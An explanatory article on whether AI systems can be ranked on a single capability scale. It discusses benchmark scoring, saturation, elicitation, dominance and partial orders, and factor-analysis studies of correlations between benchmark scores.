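# Can AI systems be ranked on a single scale of capability?

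## What does it mean to call one AI system more capable than another?

Developers, buyers and governments rank artificial intelligence (AI) systems by capability. Companies announce a new system as their most capable yet, testing firms publish league tables, and some laws and company policies attach extra duties to systems above a certain level. Ranking systems this way assumes that capability is a single quantity, like height. But one system may be better than its closest rival at mathematics and worse at office work, and then it is not obvious which of the two is more capable, or whether the question has an answer.

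Most of the systems in these rankings are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model contains billions of adjustable numbers, which its developer sets by training it first on enormous quantities of text and later on tasks and feedback. A system is the model together with everything added to it, such as standing instructions, a web browser, a way to run code, and software that lets the model work through a long job in steps. People often say "model" for both, but a test always measures the whole system.

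People usually compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. HLE-Diamond, for instance, consists of 1,000 exam questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge, and the score is the percentage a system answers correctly. Terminal-Bench-Science consists of 70 scientific research tasks that a system must carry out by typing commands into a computer. When a benchmark's tasks have no right answers, graders compare the work of two systems side by side, and the results are used to calculate an Elo rating, the method chess federations use to rate players from wins and losses. *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes how Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, runs all these kinds of benchmarks.

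### Scores and capabilities

A capability is something a system can do across a whole kind of task, while a score records how the system did on one sample of those tasks, under one set-up and one marking scheme.

The marking scheme alone can greatly change a system's score. GDP.pdf is a benchmark of 100 tasks on long professional documents, with 1,275 expert-written criteria. A task counts only if the answer meets every criterion. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led this test with 33.2%. Each task has about 13 criteria, so a system that met each criterion 92% of the time, with its misses falling at random, would pass only about a third of the tasks. Partial credit would give the same answers a far higher score.

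A benchmark also becomes saturated when scores approach its maximum, and it can then no longer separate a strong system from a stronger one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. A system much better at mathematics than GPT-6 Astra could score at most two points higher on that FrontierMath tier. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, explains that a wide range of ability produces nearly the same score at either extreme, so very low scores are also hard to tell apart. Evaluators respond by making tests harder. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics questions, but seven leading models solved 30 of them in all five attempts, so Artificial Analysis (2026) scores only the other 40.

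A system's measured capability also depends on elicitation, the work of getting it to show what it can do through prompts, tools and time to think. Many current models have an "effort" setting that controls how much computation they spend before answering. Artificial Analysis combines many benchmark scores into a single number, its Intelligence Index. On this index, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on low effort and 58 on maximum, with the cost per task rising from $0.98 to $10.04. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from the same company, scored 36 on maximum effort, one point above Opus on low effort. Evaluators mostly avoid this ambiguity by comparing each system at its strongest, which is a reasonable convention, though it compares systems at very different costs.

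A set-up can include a second model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's servers passed any request that triggered a safety filter to an older Claude model. Older models wrote about 4% of the output, so the score measures the combined system rather than Fable 5.1 alone.

Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones. A success shows that a system can do the task, provided the answer was not in its training data, but a system that fails might have succeeded with better elicitation, such as a different prompt. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra rated about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on GDPval-AA v2, a benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, and took far fewer steps per task (24 against 45). The newer model may have been worse at the work, or it may just have stopped earlier and would have closed the gap if prompted to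 check everything twice.

High scores can also mislead. Epoch AI warns that developers can tune a model for particular benchmarks, which makes it look more capable than it is. Test tasks also tend to be better defined than real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. All six, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index, fell short of the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

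### Profiles, dominance and order

Even if scores measured capability perfectly, ranking would still be a problem. Here are three invented systems and their scores on three tests, each out of 100.

| System | Mathematics | Coding | Office work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Birch | 70 | 65 | 60 |
| Cedar | 50 | 60 | 85 |

Each row is a capability profile, a list of a system's abilities or scores, one for each kind of task. System A dominates system B if A is at least as good on every test and better on at least one. Ash dominates Birch because it is better at mathematics and coding and ties with it at office work. Cedar is worse than both at mathematics and coding but better than both at office work. Two systems are incomparable if each is better than the other on some test, so that neither dominates. Cedar is therefore incomparable with both Ash and Birch.

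A total order ranks every pair of different items one above the other, as a dictionary does with words. A partial order may leave some pairs unranked. Dominance gives these systems only a partial order, because it ranks Ash above Birch but does not rank Cedar against either.

"Incomparable" does not mean "about equal". If Birch and Cedar were equally capable, then Ash, which is better than Birch, would also be better than Cedar. But Ash does not dominate Cedar, because the table shows Cedar 25 points ahead at office work.

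Averaging the test scores produces a total order, but that order depends on how the tests are weighted. With equal weights, Ash averages 70, and Birch and Cedar both average 65. If office work counts twice, Cedar comes first with 70, ahead of Ash with 67.5. Birch can't overtake Ash unless a test has negative weight. Dominance is appealing because people who disagree completely about which tests matter must still agree that Birch doesn't rank above Ash. But a single new test can end dominance. If Birch beat Ash on a fourth test, that pair would become incomparable too, and no number of extra tests can make two systems comparable once each has beaten the other on one.

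### Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra both came out in November 2026 and took the top two places in the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) compares them on these five benchmarks, among others.

| Benchmark | Task | Ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-3D | Build interactive 3D scenes, which people then judge | GPT-6.2 Astra | 1318 to 1271 (Elo) |
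| AA-Robotics v0.1 | Understand and plan actions in the physical world | GPT-6.2 Astra | 79 to 75 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve 40 research-level physics problems | Fable 5.2 | First place, with an OpenAI model second |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1, accuracy | Answer 3,000 factual questions | Fable 5.2 | First place to second |
| HLE-Diamond | Answer 1,000 exam questions | Fable 5.2 | First place to second |

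Taken at face value, neither system dominates, but the index still ranks one above the other. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives Fable 65, and Astra scores about 62, five points above GPT-6 Astra's 57.

Every figure here carries some error, because different tasks or judges would have produced slightly different numbers. For AA-3D, EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) gives Fable's 95% confidence interval, the range of ratings reasonably consistent with the data, as 1,246 to 1,297. Astra's rating of 1,318 is above that range. If Astra's rating is about as uncertain as Fable's, the 47-point gap is about two and a half times what chance would typically produce, so the lead is probably real.

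None of the other four differences comes with a stated error. Artificial Analysis describes AA-Robotics as a research preview and says that OpenAI and Anthropic models can already do most of its basic tasks, so a four-point gap there deserves little weight. For the question-and-answer tests, the number of questions gives a rough guide to the error. If a system gets about 70% right, chance in the selection of questions can move its score by about 3 points either way on a 1,000-question test, and by as much as 14 on a 40-question test. Repeating the test and giving both systems the same questions reduce this error. Fable's lead on CritPt would therefore have to be large to mean much, while a gap of four or five points would be enough on HLE-Diamond.

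Fable does not dominate Astra, because Astra is better at building 3D scenes. Astra probably does not dominate Fable either, but the evidence for this is weaker because it rests on Fable's three first places, which were reported without error bars. In a separate evaluation, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reversed the overall order. They ranked Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology, but called it bad at software engineering.

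Splits like this are common near the top. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores for the previous pair of flagships on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which places systems and benchmarks on one scale. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but lower on software engineering, 164 to 167. Even a model's successor may not be better at everything. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of OpenAI's November releases, gained two points over GPT-6.1 Sol on the Intelligence Index but lost three on a separate coding index, mostly because its answers on one test more often left out key facts. In October, six different models each led at least one of the nine benchmarks in the Intelligence Index.

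Systems that are further apart in capability seem much easier to rank. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the two best models released for download by that October, scored 28% on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, against 46% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 13% on Terminal-Bench-Science, against 59% for Opus. On those two tests, at least, Opus is ahead by margins too large to put down to luck.

### "Jagged" ability

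The common word for this unevenness is "jagged". It entered the field in 2023 with *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a working paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Edward McFowland, Ethan Mollick and colleagues. They ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The consultants with AI worked faster and better on a set of ordinary consulting tasks. But they were 19 percentage points less likely than consultants without AI to get the right answer on another task, which the researchers had chosen because it was beyond the model's abilities. The "frontier" is the boundary between what AI can and cannot do, and it is jagged because two tasks that look equally hard to a person may fall on opposite sides of it.

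In July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy applied the word "jagged" to the models themselves rather than to the boundary, writing of "jagged intelligence". He was puzzled that models could solve complex mathematical problems yet get wrong which of 9.11 and 9.9 is larger. The usage has lasted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes that Mollick called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work.

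Both early uses compare a machine with human expectations of what is hard, which leaves open how machines compare with each other. If all systems were relatively strong and weak at the same tasks, and better systems did better on every task, dominance would rank them all, however jagged each one was. Systems can be incomparable only if their relative strengths and weaknesses differ.

### What a ranking has to deliver

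Whether dominance puts AI systems in a single order depends on their actual performance profiles, and one pair of systems is enough to rule it out. If each is really better than the other on at least one of the tests, dominance does not rank them, and any ranking that includes both must order them on some other basis.

A ranking can be a useful approximation even if it doesn't order every pair of systems correctly on every test. If it ordered most pairs correctly on most tests, and its mistakes were small, a reader could learn a good deal about a system from one number. Whether such a ranking exists depends largely on how closely scores on different tests rise and fall together.

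A particular decision may depend on something other than overall capability. A studio that wants 3D scenes can read one row of the table above and ignore the index. A regulator worried about cyberattacks needs to know how well a system can carry them out. A low overall score would be poor reassurance because, as Epoch AI points out, highly specialized models can score low on the ECI and still be very capable in their own domain. Sometimes the order hardly matters. Mowshowitz recommends Fable 5.2 for long and difficult jobs but finds it not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, so a person with everyday tasks could pick either.

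## Do systems that do well on one test do well on others?

In nearly every collection of benchmarks that researchers have examined, systems that score above average on one test tend to score above average on the rest, even when one test covers physics and another covers software repair. It takes some statistics to work out how strong this tendency is and how much of it a single number can capture.

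### Correlation between tests

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together across the same systems. It is 1 when the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 when a straight line doesn't help predict one score from the other. For the invented systems Ash, Birch and Cedar, mathematics and coding scores correlate at 0.98. Mathematics and office work scores correlate at −0.95, because Cedar is the worst of the three at mathematics and the best at office work.

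Scores on real benchmarks are more like the mathematics and coding scores in that example, though less closely correlated. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) compares 34 models on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and on a software engineering test, and reports a correlation of 0.72. The best-fitting line predicts that a model scoring 60% on the coding test will score about 77% on the science test, and that one scoring 80% will score about 87%. The line accounts for 52% of the variation in science scores (the square of the correlation), leaving almost half unexplained.

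A rank correlation replaces each score with its position (first, second and so on) and correlates the positions. It ignores the size of the gaps between scores, which is useful when scores bunch up near a test's maximum.

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations for every pair among 15 benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. It then sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (One paragraph of Epoch's write-up swaps these figures, but its summary and Epoch's newsletter post give them as they appear here.) A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

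The individual correlations behind these medians are unreliable. Epoch required only five models in common for each pair of benchmarks. With five models, a rank correlation of 0.7 or higher occurs by chance about one time in nine, even if the two tests are unrelated. Epoch also warns that a correlation depends on which models took the tests. METR's time-horizon test, which measures how long a task a system can complete, covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart in age will rank in the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released after November 2024, so its rankings have more room to differ from those of other tests.

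The pattern also holds in a much larger collection of scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) assembles scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and estimates one overall score for each model. All but two of the benchmarks correlate positively with that overall score. Psychologists call a set of tests that all correlate positively with one another a "positive manifold", a pattern Charles Spearman found in people in 1904.

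### The first principal component

Twelve benchmarks have 66 pairwise correlations, too many to take in at a glance, so analysts summarize them with principal component analysis. They first rescale each test's scores to have an average of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. The first component is the weighted sum of these scores that varies the most across systems, given that the squares of the weights add up to 1. The second is the weighted sum that varies the most under the same rule while being uncorrelated with the first. Each later component is chosen the same way and is uncorrelated with all earlier ones, until there are as many components as tests. Together, the components account for all the variation in the scores, and each accounts for a share of it.

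There is a simple case in which the first component's share follows directly from the correlations. Suppose there are k tests and every pair correlates at the same positive value, r. No test stands out, so the first component gives each the same weight, 1/√k. The tests' own variances contribute 1 to the variance of this sum, and the correlations between them contribute (k − 1)r. The total variance of k rescaled tests is k, so:

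share of the first component = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

This table gives the share for a few values.

| Correlation between every pair | 4 tests | 12 tests | 40 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 8% | 3% |
| 0.50 | 63% | 54% | 51% |
| 0.79 | 84% | 81% | 80% |

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found an average rank correlation of 0.79 across twelve benchmarks on a July 2026 leaderboard. The first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variance, slightly less than the 81% the formula gives for twelve tests that all correlate at 0.79. Unequal correlations can't explain the shortfall, because for the same average they can only raise the share. The likely reason is that Zhu averaged rank correlations, while principal component analysis normally uses ordinary ones, which would have been slightly lower here.

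The formula makes large shares less surprising. Saying that one component accounts for 80% of the variance is mostly another way of saying that the tests correlate at a little under 0.8 on average. Using few tests also raises the first component's share. With four tests and a correlation of only 0.5, the share is already 63%.

### Factors, and how many to keep

Factor analysis divides each score into a part that the tests have in common and a part that belongs to one test alone. With a single factor, the model is:

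score on a test = loading × factor + remainder

The factor is a hidden quantity with one value for each system. Each test has a loading, a number that measures how strongly its scores depend on the factor. The remainder covers everything specific to that test, including skills that no other test needs, quirks of the answer format and luck. If one factor accounts for much of the variation across many tests, researchers call it a general factor. The equation can include more factors, each with its own loadings.

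With one factor and rescaled scores, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. If all the correlations are 0.79, every loading is about 0.89 and the factor accounts for 79% of the variance, slightly less than the 81% for the first component. The component's share is larger because principal component analysis in effect assumes that tests have no remainders, so its components include some of what is peculiar to each test (Kearns 2026, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*). Some papers report a factor's share of all the variance, while others report its share of only the variance that the tests have in common, which makes the same factor look larger.

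Even a table of random numbers has a largest factor, because some columns will agree by chance. Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn introduced in 1965, tests whether the factors in a real table are larger than chance would produce. The analyst generates many random tables with the same number of rows and columns, and keeps a real factor only if it is larger than the corresponding factor in most of the random tables, usually 95% of them. *AGC-Bench* (2026), a creativity benchmark, provides an example with 83 models and six creative domains. Each domain contributes one unit of variance, and the largest factor accounted for 4.89 of the six units, or 81.5%. In 95% of the random tables, the largest factor accounted for no more than 1.53 units. The other five real factors accounted for only 1.11 units in total, too little for any of them to pass the test.

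### One factor in 156 models

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) applied these methods to Artificial Analysis' scores for 156 models on ten benchmarks, which covered science, mathematics, coding, long documents, following instructions and using software tools. Only one factor passed parallel analysis, and it accounted for 75% of the total variance.

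Every benchmark loaded heavily on this factor, from 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, down to 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many subjects. Squaring these loadings shows that the factor accounts for 89% of the variation in GPQA Diamond scores and 59% in Humanity's Last Exam scores. The factor implies a correlation of 0.63 even between scores on the two benchmarks with the lowest loadings, Humanity's Last Exam and the customer-service test τ-Bench.

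The same researchers suspected that standard benchmarks miss more basic mental abilities, so they adapted three tests that psychologists use on people. In Raven's matrices, the model must supply the missing piece of a patterned grid. In a test of spatial working memory, it searches boxes for hidden tokens and loses marks for reopening boxes already shown to be empty. In the Wisconsin card test, it must work out a sorting rule from feedback and detect when the rule changes.

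The researchers left the three neuropsychological tests out of the factor analysis, so it is not certain that these tests follow the same general factor. Only ten models took them, but the models' averages on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their averages on eleven standard benchmarks (the original ten plus one with images). Overall performance on the neuropsychological tests therefore seems to rise with general capability.

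The image version of Raven's matrices may be an exception, since it correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. The open-weight model Qwen3-VL-235B solved 49% of these puzzles, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro with 40% and GPT-5 with 28%, while people average 81%. Both correlations are uncertain because they come from only ten models. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.5 to 0.97 for the 0.86 correlation and about −0.6 to 0.7 for the 0.09 correlation, so the picture puzzles might be unrelated to general capability or fairly strongly related to it.

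### Earlier studies

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) began the factor analysis of language models in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They analysed the scores of 29 models, mostly of the GPT-3 generation, on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of language-model tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They settled on three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension (33% of the variance), reasoning (17%) and language modelling (31%), which means predicting the next piece of ordinary text. They concluded that the capabilities of language models are "not monolithic".

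The three factors were correlated, however, at between 0.22 and 0.51, as we would expect if a more general factor influenced all of them. Twenty-nine models is also a small sample for this kind of analysis, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards. Burnell and colleagues repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method, which works better with small samples, and the tasks fell into much the same three groups.

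Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used far more models. They started with 3,862 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies, which left 591. Scores on their twelve tests all correlated positively, with correlations that ranged from 0.35 to 0.99 and averaged 0.73. They did not find the four groups of abilities they had expected from a standard theory of human intelligence. Parallel analysis suggested one dimension, but a statistical model with a single factor fitted badly. A better-fitting model had a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance, a smaller factor for knowledge and reading, and extra links between three pairs of very similar tests, such as two history tests that correlated at 0.97.

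A factor is more useful if it can predict scores that were not used to find it. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) tested this. It analysed the scores of 77 base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, on eight benchmarks. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. The first was close to an overall average, the second gave most weight to mathematics and coding, and the third mainly to programming. Ruan and colleagues then used such components to predict performance on other tasks. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted how GPT-4 would do on agent tasks, in which a model acts in several steps instead of just answering a question. This is better evidence of a common structure than any share of explained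 variance, because the agent tasks had no influence on the components.

In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found the most factors. They tested 60 models on 44 benchmarks and kept eight factors, including everyday language understanding, long-document comprehension, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. When they removed a random 30% of the models, all eight factors reappeared with little change. Two models had almost the same rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, but clearly different profiles across the eight factors.

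### Why the number of factors differs

These studies look as if they disagree about how many abilities AI systems have.

| Study | Models | Tests | How the researchers chose the number | Factors or dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method, which balances fit against simplicity | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis, then quality of fit | 1 general, 1 smaller |
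| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and an 85% target | 8 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* | 84 | 133 | Best prediction of hidden scores | 2 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the rule for keeping factors. Kaiser's rule keeps every factor that accounts for more variance than one average test does. Even random scores for 60 models on 44 tests would produce more than a dozen such factors, and the largest would account for about as much variance as three tests. Maimon and colleagues combined this rule with a requirement that the factors together account for 85% of the variance, which adds factors whenever the first accounts for less than that. They say that eight is not the uniquely correct number of factors.

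Parallel analysis is stricter, but how strict depends on the number of models. Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 sets of reasoning puzzles from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard. With that many models, chance correlations are small, so the largest component of a random table is worth only about 1.1 tests. Small clusters of related puzzles can exceed that, and five factors passed, even though a single factor in Kearns' model accounted for 72% of the variance that the puzzles had in common. In a random table the size of Burnell and colleagues', the largest component would be worth more than three tests. Parallel analysis therefore identifies factors that are unlikely to be due to chance, but those factors may be too small to matter.

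Another way to choose the number of dimensions is to test how well each number predicts missing scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* hides some known scores, estimates them using different numbers of dimensions, and compares the estimates with the actual scores. Two dimensions gave the smallest errors. Using more than two fit the visible scores more closely but predicted the hidden ones less well.

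The choice of tests matters just as much. A factor can appear only if several tests depend on it. If only one test in a collection measures an unusual skill, the analysis treats differences in that skill as specific to that test, and may report a single factor even though the skill is real. Haznitrama and colleagues' ten benchmarks included no dedicated image test, so their factor analysis could not reveal a separate ability with images.

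Narrow collections of tests also tend to produce one very large factor. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that the first component explained 95% of the variance in ten models' scores on 23 cybersecurity tasks. This is good evidence that the cybersecurity tasks resemble each other, but it is not evidence about mathematics or office work. Two studies that each find one factor may not have found the same factor. The creativity factor in *AGC-Bench* remained after the researchers statistically removed the effect of fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, so it was not just fluid reasoning.

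The mix of models tested can also create or remove a factor. Burnell and colleagues' sample included both base models and models trained to follow instructions. The instruction-trained models tended to be better at the reasoning tasks but worse at predicting ordinary text, which helped separate language modelling from reasoning. A sample of only instruction-trained models would lack that contrast.

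*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compares two groups of models on the same four benchmarks. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance in scores among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024. It accounted for 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to release models that reason at length before answering. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and Krakauer treats the result as provisional, but it shows that the share can change considerably even when the tests stay the same.

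Finally, some of the difference is only a matter of description. Burnell and colleagues allowed their factors to correlate, so any general ability could show up in those correlations. Maimon and colleagues required their eight factors to be uncorrelated, so a general ability would have to appear as several factors that each contribute to many tests. The same correlations between tests can fit either one strong general factor with some weaker ones or eight uncorrelated factors of more equal size. Finding eight factors therefore doesn't prove that a general one is missing.

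### Comparison with human test scores

People who do well on one mental test also tend to do well on others, but less reliably than AI systems do. According to Ilić and Gignac, human tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50, whereas the average correlations in the larger AI studies are mostly between 0.64 and 0.79. Krakauer says the first component usually accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human test batteries. Ilić and Gignac's figures are consistent with this, since the first component would account for 50–54% of the variance in twelve tests that all correlated equally at 0.45 to 0.50.

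Part of the gap may come from the choice of tests. Ilić and Gignac point out that none of their twelve tests measured spatial ability, which full human batteries include, and that similar tests correlate more strongly. They compared their result with the verbal parts of the Wechsler scales, a standard human intelligence test, which correlate with each other at 0.55 to 0.60. That is higher than for human tests in general but well below the 0.73 they found for AI systems.

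Human scores are also noisier. People get tired and lose concentration, and they can't sit tests with thousands of questions. Ilić and Gignac estimate that the reliability of human subtests is about 0.75 to 0.80 in practice, where 1 would mean no random error, compared with a median of 0.97 for their AI tests. Random error lowers correlations. If two human tests each have a reliability of 0.80, an underlying correlation of 0.59 will be measured as 0.47. This could account for almost half of the gap in correlations between people and language models. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at their six shortest AI tests, the average correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.63, still above the human figure.

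Human studies usually compare people of similar ages, while AI studies often compare small or old models with much larger and newer ones. Krakauer notes that this raises the correlations, because early models are bad at everything and late models are good at everything. Giving the same tests to five-year-olds and adults would produce very high correlations for the same reason.

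## Why do scores on different tests rise together?

The correlations show that AI systems' scores rise together, but not why. If all the scores depend on one ability, a system that leads on today's tests will probably also lead on tasks nobody has tested. If scores rise together only because developers train for every popular test, the ranking may not hold for tasks they didn't train for.

Researchers have proposed five main explanations, and more than one may be true. Models may have a single underlying ability that helps with everything. Newer and larger models may be better at everything than older and smaller ones. Developers all train on much the same text, which teaches many skills at once. They may also be working on every popular benchmark at the same time. People may publish and keep using the benchmarks whose scores happen to rise together.

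### "Deep" and "contingent" worlds

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two extreme explanations. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and all a developer can do is raise it. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes completely unrelated work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of that work.

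Some AI systems have been good at only one task, while others have been good at many. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next piece of web text, yet they overtook specialized programs at many language tasks.

Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case, so Epoch AI examined what remained after accounting for general capability. It ran a principal component analysis on the scores behind its capability index, using only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. Every benchmark had a positive weight on the first component, which accounted for about half the variance, compared with 75–80% in several of the studies above. Epoch's share may be lower because its benchmarks are more varied and include video, computer games and using a desktop computer.

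The second component was only borderline significant in a parallel analysis. It gave positive weight to tests in which a model acts over many steps, such as doing office jobs in a simulated company, and negative weight to video understanding and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all OpenAI's.

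Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. The evidence is weak partly because Epoch filled in missing scores using the five most similar models. A Claude model's missing score could come largely from other Claude models, making the family look more distinctive. But a similar split appeared in 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index overall and lower on software engineering.

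Developers' spending may be better evidence that general improvements don't raise every skill equally. Developers invest heavily in specialized training data, including practice environments for particular industries, and they would have little reason to if general improvements were enough. But Epoch AI points out that practice in one industry might also improve performance in others.

### Newer and larger models

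Mixing old and new models raises the correlations between tests, and would do so even if the tests measured unrelated skills. To measure this effect, researchers can use a model's size or release date to predict its score on each test, subtract that prediction from the actual score, and correlate the differences across tests.

Kearns did this for size, using the 4,395 models and 19 sets of puzzles described earlier. For each set, he fitted an S-shaped curve relating a model's score to how many adjustable numbers it has. Size accounted for 12% to 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the set. Subtracting its effect lowered the average rank correlation between sets from 0.64 to 0.48, and the correlations for a few pairs became slightly negative. Size explains some of the correlation, but most of it remains among models of similar size.

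Kearns also argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for size, but his results only partly support this. Size explained just under half of the variation in his own dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variance the puzzles shared. When he stretched the scale near its top and bottom to allow for scores bunching there, he found three factors instead, which explained 41%, 37% and 14%. Adding size to this analysis barely changed the split. The factor's dominance therefore depended more on how he scaled the scores than on whether he accounted for size.

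*BenchScope* (2026) reports a similar adjustment for model size across 3,502 models from a public leaderboard. All 15 pairs of benchmarks still correlated positively, though the correlation between a mathematics test and MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, fell from about 0.5 to 0.32. But in a selected group of 188 models, the same two tests correlated at −0.63 after the adjustment, so the choice of models can reverse the sign of a correlation even when size is held constant.

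Developers of leading models rarely publish the models' sizes, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. The main analysis used 96 configurations, each a model at one effort setting, that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Zhu calls four of the benchmarks "economic" because they imitate paid work or long tasks with software tools. Zhu set four hypotheses and their pass marks before collecting the data, so that they could not be changed to fit the results.

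| Hypothesis | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | Over 50% of common variance | 74.5%, passed |
| The factor reflects release date | Date explains at least 30% of it, and removing date lowers its share by at least 15 points | Date explained about 50%, but the share fell by 14.9 points, so this narrowly failed |
| Economic benchmarks form their own factor | A separate factor passes parallel analysis after date adjustment | Only one factor passed, so this failed |
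| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | A gain too large to be chance, on most of the four benchmarks | Passed with the best-fitting methods |

If an analysis extracts only one factor, that factor holds 100% of the common variance by definition. Zhu therefore extracted three factors and measured the first one's share of the common variance, which fell from 74.5% to 59.6% when Zhu removed the effect of date. The 95% interval for the change runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7, so date might explain almost none of the first factor's share or close to half of it. With only one configuration per model, the fall was 24.1 points.

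For the fourth hypothesis, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of those eleven explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. Using three factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), with scores scaled to a variance of 1. Three factors also predicted scores better than the average did on seven of the eight other benchmarks.

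These gains came from linear methods, which predict a score by adding up weighted inputs. The result reversed with two decision-tree methods, which sort models into groups through yes-or-no splits. With those, the plain average had the smaller squared error, by 0.18 and 0.23. The tree methods were less accurate, and 96 configurations are probably too few for them, so the linear result deserves more weight. It suggests that models differ in more than one way, but that accounting for the extra differences improves predictions only a little.

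Krakauer also removed the effect of release date from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, with all ten pairs still positive. Because this adjustment also removes real progress, it would hide much of the evidence for a general ability that increased with each generation of models. Even after the adjustment, among models released at about the same time, those that did better on one test still tended to do better on the others.

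There is little evidence that this tendency is weakening. Krakauer found that the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 64% after reasoning models arrived, but the later group had only four models. Random scores for four models on four tests would give a first component of about 60% on average, so the later group shows little sign of a common factor. However, one or two unusual models could be responsible for this.

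Krakauer also argues that models are specializing in ways the general factor doesn't capture. After he removed the first component from the five-benchmark data, seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But an average of about −0.25 is almost unavoidable with five tests. The benchmarks had nearly equal weights in that component, so what was left of each model's scores had to add up to about zero, and a model above zero on one test had to be below it on others. The two correlations that remained clearly positive are more revealing. Competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with short programming tasks (0.53). These pairs may be smaller groups of related skills.

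### Shared text and overlapping skills

Language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which Krakauer suggests may make their scores correlate. Web text mixes mathematics, code, law and history, so a model that learns more from it improves at all of them. This makes scores rise together because models differ in how much they learn. If they had all learned the same amount from the shared text, they would all score about the same.

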